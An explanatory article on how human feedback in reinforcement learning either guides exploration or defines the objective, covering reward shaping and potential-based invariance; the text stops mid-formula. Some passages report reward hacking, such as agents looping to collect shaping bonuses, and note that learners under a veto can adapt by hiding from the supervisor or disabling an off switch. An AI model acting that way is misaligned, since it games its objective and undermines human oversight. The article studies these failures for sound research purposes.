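# Human feedback in reinforcement learning: guiding exploration or defining the objective

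## How reinforcement learning works and where people enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn higher scores. Engineers use it to train robot arms, game-playing programs and chatbots. People have given such programs feedback for two purposes. In some systems the designers have already set the goal, and a person's ratings, hints or demonstrations only help the program reach it sooner. In others the designers build the goal itself from people's judgements. The person giving feedback may not notice the difference, and may even be answering the same question in both cases. But a bad hint, at least in principle, only slows the learning, while a bad judgement built into the goal changes which behaviour the training produces.

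### The basic machinery

A cleaning robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a charging dock in cell 5. The *state* is the information about the situation that the robot's choice can depend on, here the number of its cell. The *actions* are a step left and a step right. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, here 1 for arriving at the dock and 0 otherwise. Arrival ends the episode. This reward is a *task reward* because the designers set it without using anyone's feedback. A *policy* is the robot's rule for acting, which gives the probability of stepping left or right in each cell.

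Training aims at a high *return*, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from cell 1 to the dock takes four steps and earns 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, while one that takes eight steps earns 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. Both routes end in the same single reward, but discounting makes the direct route better. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, and stepping left or right would score the same everywhere except in cell 4.

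The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state. For the policy "always step right", the values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For "always step left", they are all 0. A policy is best if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

The robot starts without these numbers and has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, set out, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from *s* to a new state *s′* with reward *r*, the algorithm corrects the entry:

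$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If every entry starts at zero and α = 0.5, the robot's first step from cell 4 into the dock raises the entry for "right in cell 4" from 0 to 0.5. On the next pass, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns no reward, but it leads to a cell with an entry of 0.5, so "right in cell 3" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Each later pass carries some of the dock's value one cell further back.

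### When the learner never meets a reward

The robot learns nothing until it first reaches the dock. Before then, every reward and every table entry is 0, so the bracket in the formula is 0 and the table doesn't change. In a corridor of five cells, random wandering soon gets the robot to the dock. But if the dock is behind twenty junctions, each with one correct turn and one wrong turn that sends the robot back to the start, random turning succeeds on about one attempt in a million.

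Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, describes the exploration problem: the learner must first reach the goal by chance, and as that chance approaches zero, the learning time grows without limit. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is a common test case. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, count it among the hardest games for reinforcement learning because points are so rare.

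Some exploration methods need no human help. The simplest takes a random action with some small probability and the best-known action otherwise, but this doesn't help when the route has twenty junctions. Others give the learner a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but in a large environment it can then spend its time on states that have nothing to do with the task. A person who can see where the dock is could spare the learner most of this searching. Lin described teaching as outside guidance for a search.

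### What people can supply

Suppose a household robot is learning to put mugs on a shelf. Human input can take at least these forms:

- Ratings: the robot sets a mug down, and a person presses "good" or "bad", or gives a number between −1 and 1.
- Comparisons: a person watches clips of two attempts and picks the better one.
- Demonstrations: a person moves the robot's arm by hand through the whole job.
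- Advice: a person types "if the mug is full, keep it level".
- Interventions: a person stops the arm just before it hits a glass and moves it to where it should have gone.

The boundaries between these are unclear, and researchers have not used the terms consistently. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstration from advice by whether the teacher has to perform the task. They also separate guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. A correction, the closest thing in their survey to an intervention, provides more information than a low rating because it includes the right action as well as indicating that the last one was wrong.

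Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for collecting human guidance. It can specify a task for which nobody can write a reward function or give a demonstration, and it can speed up learning where a reward function or demonstrations already exist. Almost any form of input on the list could serve either purpose.

Comparisons need an extra step, because a comparison yields only a winner and the algorithm needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic formula. Give each attempt *x* an unknown score *f(x)*, and assume that a person picks A over B with probability

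$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{f(A)}}{e^{f(A)} + e^{f(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(A) - f(B))}}$$

When two attempts have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either, and a wider gap makes them more likely to choose the one with the higher score. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. If people prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, so the fitted gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If they also prefer B to C in 75 of 100, A ends up about 2.20 above C, and the formula predicts that people would pick A over C 90% of the time, though nobody has compared those two. A neural network that computes *f* can also score attempts that no person has watched. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores.

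### One reward function, two jobs

The reward in the corridor only marks the goal, as textbooks recommend. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes the advice of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard introduction to the field, that reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Designers seldom follow this advice, because a reward given only at the goal leaves the learner with the exploration problem. They add points for partial progress and adjust them until the learner improves. Of the 24 expert practitioners in the paper's survey, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

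This adjusting is risky. Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world, where the agent should keep itself fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the expert wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from the task. This was partly because the experts scored each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm adds up the scores over a whole episode.

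Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) point out in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that a reward function determines both which behaviour is best and how the learner explores to find it. They observe that these purposes are independent and that a designer can separate them.

Earlier work had made the same split without involving human feedback. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) called the two roles "evaluation and guidance" and noted that conventional practice uses one reward for both. An experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), shows how much the best reward for guidance can differ from the one used for evaluation. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm it could see only when standing on the same spot, and the designers measured success only by worms eaten. A bird rewarded only for eating averaged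 0.0000086 worms per step, far below the 0.006 of a bird moving at random. The researchers then searched for the reward that would lead to the most worms eaten. The best one put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not done recently, and it raised the average to 0.0745 worms per step. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead. The benefit of a separate guiding reward disappeared once the bird could plan far enough, because the reward had been making up for its limited planning.

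A person can guide a robot's exploration by comparing its attempts at a task. For example, a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf, but none of its early attempts succeed. A person compares an attempt that leaves the mug on the floor with one that lifts it to just below the shelf, and judges the second to be better. From many such judgments, the Bradley–Terry formula yields a score for every position of the arm and mug.

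Engineers can use that score only to guide the search. A sensor on the shelf supplies the task reward, which is 1 when the mug stands there, and the score selects the positions from which the arm makes its next random tries. Suppose the camera angle misleads the person into preferring attempts where the mug hovers in front of the shelf. The arm will waste many tries there, but putting the mug on the shelf remains the best policy because the sensor gives no reward for hovering.

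Suppose instead that there is no sensor and the score itself is the reward. The person's mistake now makes hovering the best policy, and further training makes the arm hover more reliably. The question put to the person and the formula are the same as before. Torne and colleagues compared both uses of the score on simulated robot tasks, always asking which of two states is closer to the goal.

The person's words alone don't show which use is right. Someone who praises the lift is probably praising a step towards the shelf, and would be annoyed to get a robot that lifts mugs for the sake of lifting them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of a woman who chooses to eat vegetables. She may love the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health, and a helpful assistant should cook differently in the two cases. Common reward-learning methods do not separate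 what people choose as a means from what they value as an end.

### From advice to learned objectives

The idea of teaching a machine as people teach a child goes back to Alan Turing in 1950. In the reinforcement learning of the 1990s, designers generally wrote the reward by hand and used people to speed up learning. Lin gave a learner recorded solutions from a teacher. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) had an observer watch the learner and write suggestions as short programs, which the learner could refine through later experience. Other researchers gave intermediate rewards, a practice they named "shaping" after B. F. Skinner's method of training animals. In the following decade, more systems learned from people's ratings. Isbell and Shelton (2001) let users of LambdaMOO, an online community, reward and punish a software agent named Cobot, and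 collected 3,171 such events from 254 people in five months. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone trained an agent from a human trainer's reinforcement. They used "shaping" in Skinner's sense, but noted that much of the field reserved the word for adding a signal to the environment's own reward.

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared short clips of behaviour, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the network's output served as the reward. Developers of language models later adopted the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Metz, Lindner and colleagues describe RLHF as a technique for environments that have no reward function, alongside an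 older tradition in which people help a learner through large or sparsely rewarded environments. That tradition continues in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), which defines guidance as human input that biases the agent's exploration.

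## The two roles defined, and tests that tell them apart

Both traditions use the same kinds of human input, so an exact definition has to rest on what the training does with that input. Write *F* for everything people tell the learner during training. A training procedure combines *F* with any rewards from the environment into an objective *J_F*, which gives every policy a number. The best policies are the ones that no other policy beats:

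$$\Pi^*(F) = \{\pi : J_F(\pi) \ge J_F(\pi') \text{ for every policy } \pi'\}$$

The feedback is an *exploration aid* if this set is the same for every possible feedback record *F*, and a *specification* if at least two possible records lead to different sets. "Objective" here means whatever training would settle on with unlimited experience, which may differ from what the designers intended.

The role of feedback does not depend on its form, and a small change in the learning rule can switch the same feedback from one role to the other. An example from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* can be told with a robot and two rooms. The robot can stay in room A and earn 0.9 per step, or move to room B and earn 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. Then a supervisor begins to interrupt the robot. At each step in room B, there is a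 50% chance that the supervisor sends it back to A with no reward for that step. If these interruptions count toward the value of moving, that value falls to 1.6 and staying becomes the best policy.

Q-learning still learns that moving to B is best despite the interruptions, because its update uses the highest table entry for the next state, whatever the robot then does. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the entry for the action that actually comes next, even if the supervisor forced it, so it learns to stay in A. The same interruptions therefore change the set of best policies under Sarsa but not under Q-learning.

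Identifying the role of the feedback requires reading the algorithm's update rule. It is not enough to know whether the algorithm evaluates the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or a different one, as Q-learning does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes a version of Sarsa that still evaluates its current policy but draws the next action from that policy instead of using the action the supervisor imposed. This version ignores interruptions, just as Q-learning does.

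### Four tests on one robot arm

Nobody can list every possible *F*, so in practice one has to test some of them. The mug-shelving arm is convenient for this because it comes in two versions. In the sensor version, the score from the person's comparisons only guides the search, while in the score version that score is the reward.

One test is to replace the feedback with noise, for example by letting a coin flip answer every comparison. In the sensor version, the arm begins its tries from scattered positions and takes longer to shelve its first mug, but the reward for doing so is unchanged. In the score version, the coin flips determine the goal. After a few hundred answers, some positions will have high scores by luck, and the arm will learn to go there. After very many answers, the scores will even out, and all policies will do about equally well in episodes of equal length. Torne and colleagues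 ran this test in simulation on a system that used comparisons only to guide exploration. Even with heavy noise, the learner found a solution, though it needed more steps. Success under noise is good evidence that the feedback is an exploration aid, but failure is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a learner without useful hints may never reach a goal behind twenty junctions in the time available.

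One test is to withdraw the feedback late in training. Once the arm shelves mugs reliably, the engineers remove the score and keep training. The sensor version still has its reward, but the score version has lost its own, so further training has no objective. The engineers have to remove the fitted score itself, because it continues to stand in for people's judgements after they leave. They also have to keep training, since a frozen policy behaves the same whatever they remove.

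One test is to make the feedback contradict the task reward, as the misleading camera angle does. Given enough training, the agent ends up choosing the shelf in the sensor version and hovering in the score version, which has no task reward to count against hovering. The test is most useful for procedures that add the two signals together, because their design alone doesn't show which signal will prevail.

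One of the four tests is whether the person's answers would still matter if the arm had unlimited experience and could try every action in every position as often as it liked. They would matter as much as ever in the score version, but they wouldn't matter in the sensor version. This test is the closest of the four to the definition, but it depends on the learner continuing to explore. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the learner never stops trying every action in every state, and feedback can break that assumption. Orseau and Armstrong show that a supervisor who always interrupts in some situation can prevent the learner from ever finding the best policy, so they keep the probability of interruption below 1 and let it approach 1 slowly. Torne and colleagues' system has a similar safeguard. It picks starting positions at random, favoring those with high scores,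 so no position it has reached is ruled out. An arm that always started from the single highest-scoring position might never recover from a mistake.

### Feedback as evidence

In the score version, the goal is whatever the person prefers, even if that is hovering. Another approach treats human input as evidence about a goal that exists independently of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach even to a reward function that an engineer writes by hand. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths while keeping off the grass, and she sets the rewards accordingly. She doesn't think of lava, so when the robot encounters some, her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through it.

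Their robot instead infers what Alice probably intended. Let *w* stand for the reward she wrote and *w\** for the one she wanted. The model assumes that she was more likely to write a function that would have served her well in the terrain she had in mind:

$$P(w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{reward under } w^* \text{ when a robot follows } w \text{ in that terrain}]\big)$$

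The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. Her terrain contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there, and her function gives no reason to favour either. The robot then plans for the worst of the rewards that remain plausible, so it drives around the lava. On simulated maps with 5% lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward function literally. However, it also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. And if its initial range of possibilities contains nothing close to the reward Alice wanted, it cannot infer that reward. The robot could also ask the user for help, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), where the user chooses between candidate reward functions.

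An *assistance game* extends the idea to a human and a robot acting together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which both players receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

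Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that takes this to show a clear preference will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by giving up 0.04 to send the more accurate signal. How much an action reveals thus depends on what the human would have done with a different θ, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the human's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

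Evidence of this kind fits neither role neatly. The human's actual θ fixes the right thing to make, and the feedback only helps the robot find it. But the robot can only calculate the reward it expects given what it has seen, and different feedback changes which behaviour is best by that measure. By the tests, this feedback is closer to defining the objective. If a coin picks the human's two items, the robot will often make the wrong thing, and practice at making staples won't reveal θ. Evidence still has an advantage over specification, because a robot that learns about the coin can ignore the two items and fall back on its initial beliefs. In the score version of the mug task, the arm has no other objective to fall back on.

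Assistance games have been slow to move from theory to practice. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, propose them as an alternative to RLHF that removes incentives for deceptive behaviour, but note that earlier work had explored them only in simple settings. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game.

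### Vetoes and final evaluations

A veto removes an action without changing how the others rank. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and entering lava gives −200. When the learner tries to step into lava, a supervisor blocks the move, keeps the learner where it is and sends a penalty of at least 200. The best policies never enter the lava, so the veto doesn't change which policies are best and only lets the learner find out about lava without entering it.

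A supervisor with imperfect knowledge can keep that property by leaving a margin for error. Suppose the supervisor's estimate of every action's value is within β of the truth (β here is an error, unrelated to Alice's skill). The best action can look up to β worse than it is, and another action can look up to β better, so the best action can appear at most 2β worse than the top-rated one. If the supervisor blocks only actions that appear more than 2β worse than the top-rated one, the best action is never blocked, and any other action that remains is at most 4β worse than the best.

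A stricter supervisor may block the best action, and then the best *permitted* behaviour does depend on the veto. This resembles specification, but a pure veto can only forbid actions, not make one permitted action better than another. Whether the learner adapts to the veto again depends on the learning rule. Langlois and Everitt show that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, so the learner may go on attempting the forbidden action. Evolution strategies, which score whole policies by the total reward they collect, do adapt, but the adaptation can include hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch.

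People may also judge a system only after training. In BASALT, a competition set in the video game Minecraft, researchers submit agents for tasks such as building a waterfall and photographing it, and people compare the finished agents in pairs. These comparisons have the same form as the ones about mugs, but no agent learns from them, so they play neither role.

Keeping evaluation out of training takes some care. Rohin Shah, one of BASALT's designers, warns that researchers may overestimate how well their algorithms learn from human feedback because they tune the algorithms' settings using the true reward. The designers chose tasks that only people could judge because, as Shah explains, any automated evaluation could be turned into a reward function. Evaluation can also affect the result through selection. If a developer trains fifty agents and releases the one that evaluators like best,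 the evaluators' preferences become part of the objective, even though none of the agents learned from them.

### Hard cases

Engineers often train a policy to copy a few demonstrations and then improve it by reinforcement learning on a task reward. The later stage's objective does not include the demonstrations, so they are an exploration aid. With unlimited experience and continued exploration, they would not affect which policies count as best.

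Real training stops sooner, and the finished policy may keep a habit copied from the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues cite two programs for the board game Go. The one that started by imitating human experts was weaker than the one that learned from scratch, though both had the objective of winning. The programs also differed in other ways, so the imitation may not fully explain the gap. The definition makes the role of the demonstrations clear here, but how much they shape the finished policy is a matter of degree. Their role changes if the later stage also penalises the policy for departing from them, because they are then part of the objective.

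Feedback can also decide between equally good policies. Suppose the sensor accepts a mug at either end of the shelf and the person prefers the left. If the person's answers only guide the search, both ends are still optimal and the feedback is an exploration aid, even if every mug ends up on the left because of it. If the designers add a rule that the answers break ties, only the left end is optimal, and the feedback is a specification even though following it doesn't reduce the task reward.

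The hardest case is a rating that designers add to the task reward with a fixed weight λ. Say the arm is holding a mug in front of the shelf. It can place the mug, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or hover, which earns a rating of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, hovering forever is worth

$$\lambda(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10\lambda$$

Below λ = 0.1 the arm should place the mug, and above it the arm should hover.

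That threshold applies only to this choice. Other choices are closer in task return, and some are exact ties, which any positive weight can decide. So by the strict definition such a rating is nearly always a specification, however small its weight. The well-known exception is potential-based shaping, which ties the added reward to changes in a score for each state. A more informative test is how much task reward the agent can lose by following the ratings. Ratings between −1 and 1 can raise or lower a policy's return by at most λ/(1 − γ), so they can change which of two policies ranks higher only if their task returns differ by no more than 2λ/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01.

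Designers who mean only to guide exploration can change the objective by accident. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that extra rewards meant to help learning may favour behaviour that merely correlates with success, which can lead to reward hacking.

In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) deliberately used reward shaping to change the objective, not just to guide exploration. In one task, a learner on a 5 × 5 grid earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every step forward but nothing for turning, so it just turned on the spot. A simulated user marked the turning as unwanted, a neural network learned to predict the marks, and training applied a penalty of λ times the prediction. With λ = 0.1, the learner needed an average of only three marks to perform about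 as well as one trained with the correct reward from the start. With λ = 0.01 or 0.05, it still had not reached that level after 50 rounds. In a stock-keeping task, the smallest λ produced a better policy than the faulty reward alone, but not the one the user wanted.

Even here the weight of the feedback was not quite fixed, because the network predicted how many times the user had marked a behaviour, and each repeated mark raised the penalty. A user who marked the behaviour more times might have overridden the reward with a smaller λ. Gajcin and colleagues call their method "reward shaping", which usually suggests an exploration aid, but they designed it to override the reward it was added to.

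## Shaping rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Most designers who add a shaping reward want to keep the goal and reach it sooner, but a bonus that looks sensible can change the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal, with no penalty for heading away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty for riding back.

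A short corridor reproduces the problem. A robot stands two cells from a goal that pays 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. The designers add a bonus of 1 for each step nearer. Walking straight to the goal now earns 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 10) ≈ 11.9. But the robot can also step nearer, step back, and repeat this forever, collecting the bonus on every other step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

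The best policy now avoids the goal, because arriving would end the supply of bonuses.

### Why the extra reward cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that cannot do this. The designers give every state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, as a guess at how promising the state is. When the learner moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives the task reward plus

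$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged, a property known as *policy invariance*. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of *T* steps, discounting each as usual:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})]$$

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. Only the two ends remain:

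$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In an endless episode, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. In an episode that ends, the designers make it zero by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy starting there gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Because the amount is the same for every possible trajectory, it is also the same on average when the environment is random.

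In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A step from two cells away to one cell away earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98. The final step into the goal earns a shaping reward of 1 as well as the 10. The returns from two cells away are then:

| Policy | Task reward alone | Bonus of 1 per step nearer | Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace back and forth | 0 | 50.3 | 2 |
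| Walk to the goal | 9.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

The potential makes both returns exactly 2 higher than under the task reward alone, so walking to the goal keeps its lead of 9.9. If someone reversed the sign of the potential, setting Φ to plus the distance, both returns would be 2 lower instead, and the lead would still be 9.9.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop may well earn a positive shaping reward, but looping cannot raise the total above what any other policy gets. This corrects an explanation sometimes given for the theorem, that a loop earns no shaping reward. In the corridor, a robot that stands still two cells from the goal earns 0.02 at every step. Over an endless episode, its discounted total is 2, the same as for pacing.

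The γ in the formula cancels the gain from moving to a high-potential state and staying there. Suppose a robot starts at a potential of 0, moves to a state with a potential of 20 and stays. Under the formula, it loses 0.2 for each step it stays, which over time cancels the gain from the move. If the designers left out γ and rewarded only the difference in potential, the robot would lose nothing by staying and would keep its 20, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

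The shift also applies at every state within an episode. For any policy, shaping changes the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, −Φ(s). Klassen notes that potential-based shaping therefore preserves near-best policies too. For example, a policy that falls 0.5 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.5 short under the task reward.

### In what sense the form is necessary

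Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to their abstract, any transformation other than potential-based shaping may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. The exceptions are harmless changes, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Later papers often shorten this result to the claim that policy invariance requires a potential, without these qualifications.

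A smaller bonus in the corridor shows why the qualification matters. If each step nearer earns 0.1 instead of 1, pacing is worth 5.0 and walking to the goal is worth 10.1, so the best policy is still to walk to the goal, even though this bonus is not potential-based. The bonus is safe only because the reward at the goal is 10. If that reward were 1, walking there would be worth about 1.2 and pacing would be better. A designer who knows the environment can find many safe bonuses that are not potential-based, but one who doesn't know how the environment works or what its rewards are can rely only on the potential form.

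### Where episodes end

When an episode ends after a few steps, discounting barely shrinks γᵀΦ(s_T), so the potential of the last state matters. Suppose a pit beside the robot ends the episode without reward, and a person who has misread the camera image gives it a potential of 20. Falling in would add 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 to the return, twice the value of walking to the goal. The guarantee therefore requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero, whatever the person thinks of it.

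Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule when a time limit cuts an episode short. Breaking the rule does less harm when the limit is long. For example, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), which studies navigation by an agent with a limited view, uses a limit of 324 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the leftover term is at most 4% of the largest potential.

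Setting the potential to zero when an episode ends can give failure a larger shaping reward than progress. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, then two cells from the goal, falling into the pit earns 0 + 2 = 2, while a step towards the goal earns only 1.01. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* shows the same effect with lava. At half the maximum distance from the goal, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. Episodes that end in lava and episodes that end at the goal still receive the same total shaping reward, so they differ only in task reward. But a learner that has never reached the goal hasn't yet collected that reward, so the lava can look better for a while.

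### A first guess at the values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what the potentials do inside the learner. Take two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state *s*. When the robot first steps from two cells away to one cell away, the shaped learner corrects its entry by

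$$\alpha\,[\,1.01 + 0.99 \times 0 - 0\,] = 1.01\,\alpha$$

and the other learner by

$$\alpha\,[\,0 + 0.99 \times (-1) - (-2)\,] = 1.01\,\alpha$$

Wiewiora proved by induction that the corrections always match. If all earlier corrections were equal, the two tables still differ by Φ(s), and that difference has the same effect on the next correction as the shaping reward. The difference is also the same for every action in a state, so the two learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, as the usual methods do.

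A potential is therefore a first guess at the values, which later experience overwrites. In the corridor, both entries for a cell start out equal, so the guess favours neither direction at first. One step towards the goal raises the entry for that direction by 1.01α, and one step away lowers the other entry by 0.97α. The robot learns which direction is better after trying each once, before it has ever reached the goal.

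The best potential would be the true value of each state, which Ng and colleagues proposed approximating. In one of their test tasks, an agent crossed a grid to the opposite corner, with a penalty of 1 for each step. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to allow for failed moves, and used minus the result as the potential. In another task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had.

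But even perfect potentials don't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25 × 25 grid the true values as potentials. The best action in each state then earned a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action earned less, so the agent should have been able to recognise good moves immediately. Whether it did depended on the initial action values in its table. When they were all 1, each action it tried looked worse than the untried ones, so it had to try them all. When they were all −1, even a poor move looked better than the untried ones, so the agent repeated it. In both cases, it failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked much better, and 0.01 worked best because untried actions no longer tied with the good ones.

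Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential can correct such a mismatch without changing which states the designers prefer. But it also changes the shaping reward for ending an episode, possibly by a lot, so the agent may rush towards any ending or avoid them all. Discounting can also make the shaping reward penalize progress, and no constant fully removes this problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 50 to 50.4 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 ≈ −0.1.

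*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because the theorem concerns the result of learning, not how long it takes. Even with a good potential, the gains can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. The more useful difference was that results were much less sensitive to the size of the potential-based terms than to the size of the ordinary bonuses.

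### Potentials for actions, changing opinions and subgoals

People often want to advise a learner about actions, for example "turn left here", but a potential for states cannot express this directly. Researchers extended the formula to potentials Φ(s, a) of a state and an action. The sum still cancels except for −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the learner must therefore add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

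Forgetting to add the potentials back when choosing an action can turn good advice into bad. Suppose turning left is worth 9.9 and turning right 9, and a person who favours left gives it a potential of 2 and right a potential of 0. After training, the table contains 7.9 for left and 9 for right, so a learner that takes the higher entry turns right. Adding the potentials back restores left to 9.9, and the learner turns left.

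A person may also change their mind during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials can vary over time without changing the best policies. If someone raises a state's potential from 5 to 8 while the learner is in it, the formula still subtracts 5 when the learner leaves, because it credited 5 on arrival. Müller and Kudenko note that such shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing starting values, so Wiewiora's result does not apply.

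Potentials can also depend on the history of an episode. People find it easy to name subgoals, such as "go through the door, then to the shelf", but giving a high potential to the doorway alone doesn't help much, since the learner gains reward on entering it and loses reward on leaving. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) made the potential grow with the number of subgoals the learner had reached in order, so that it stayed high after the learner moved on. They proved that the best policies stay the same, because the potential left over depends on the past and not on the next action. For navigation tasks, they collected subgoals from ten people, half of them computer science students. Their method learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning and shaping with random subgoals, both in navigation and in a task where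 a robot picked up objects.

### A guarantee that failed

All these methods require somebody to produce a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to remove that requirement in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. They wanted a person to be able to reward any action in any state, and an algorithm to find potentials with the same effect.

Their algorithm trains a second value function Φ alongside the main one, using the negative of the person's advice as its reward. Write *A(s, a)* for the advice. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

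$$\Phi(s,a) = -A(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

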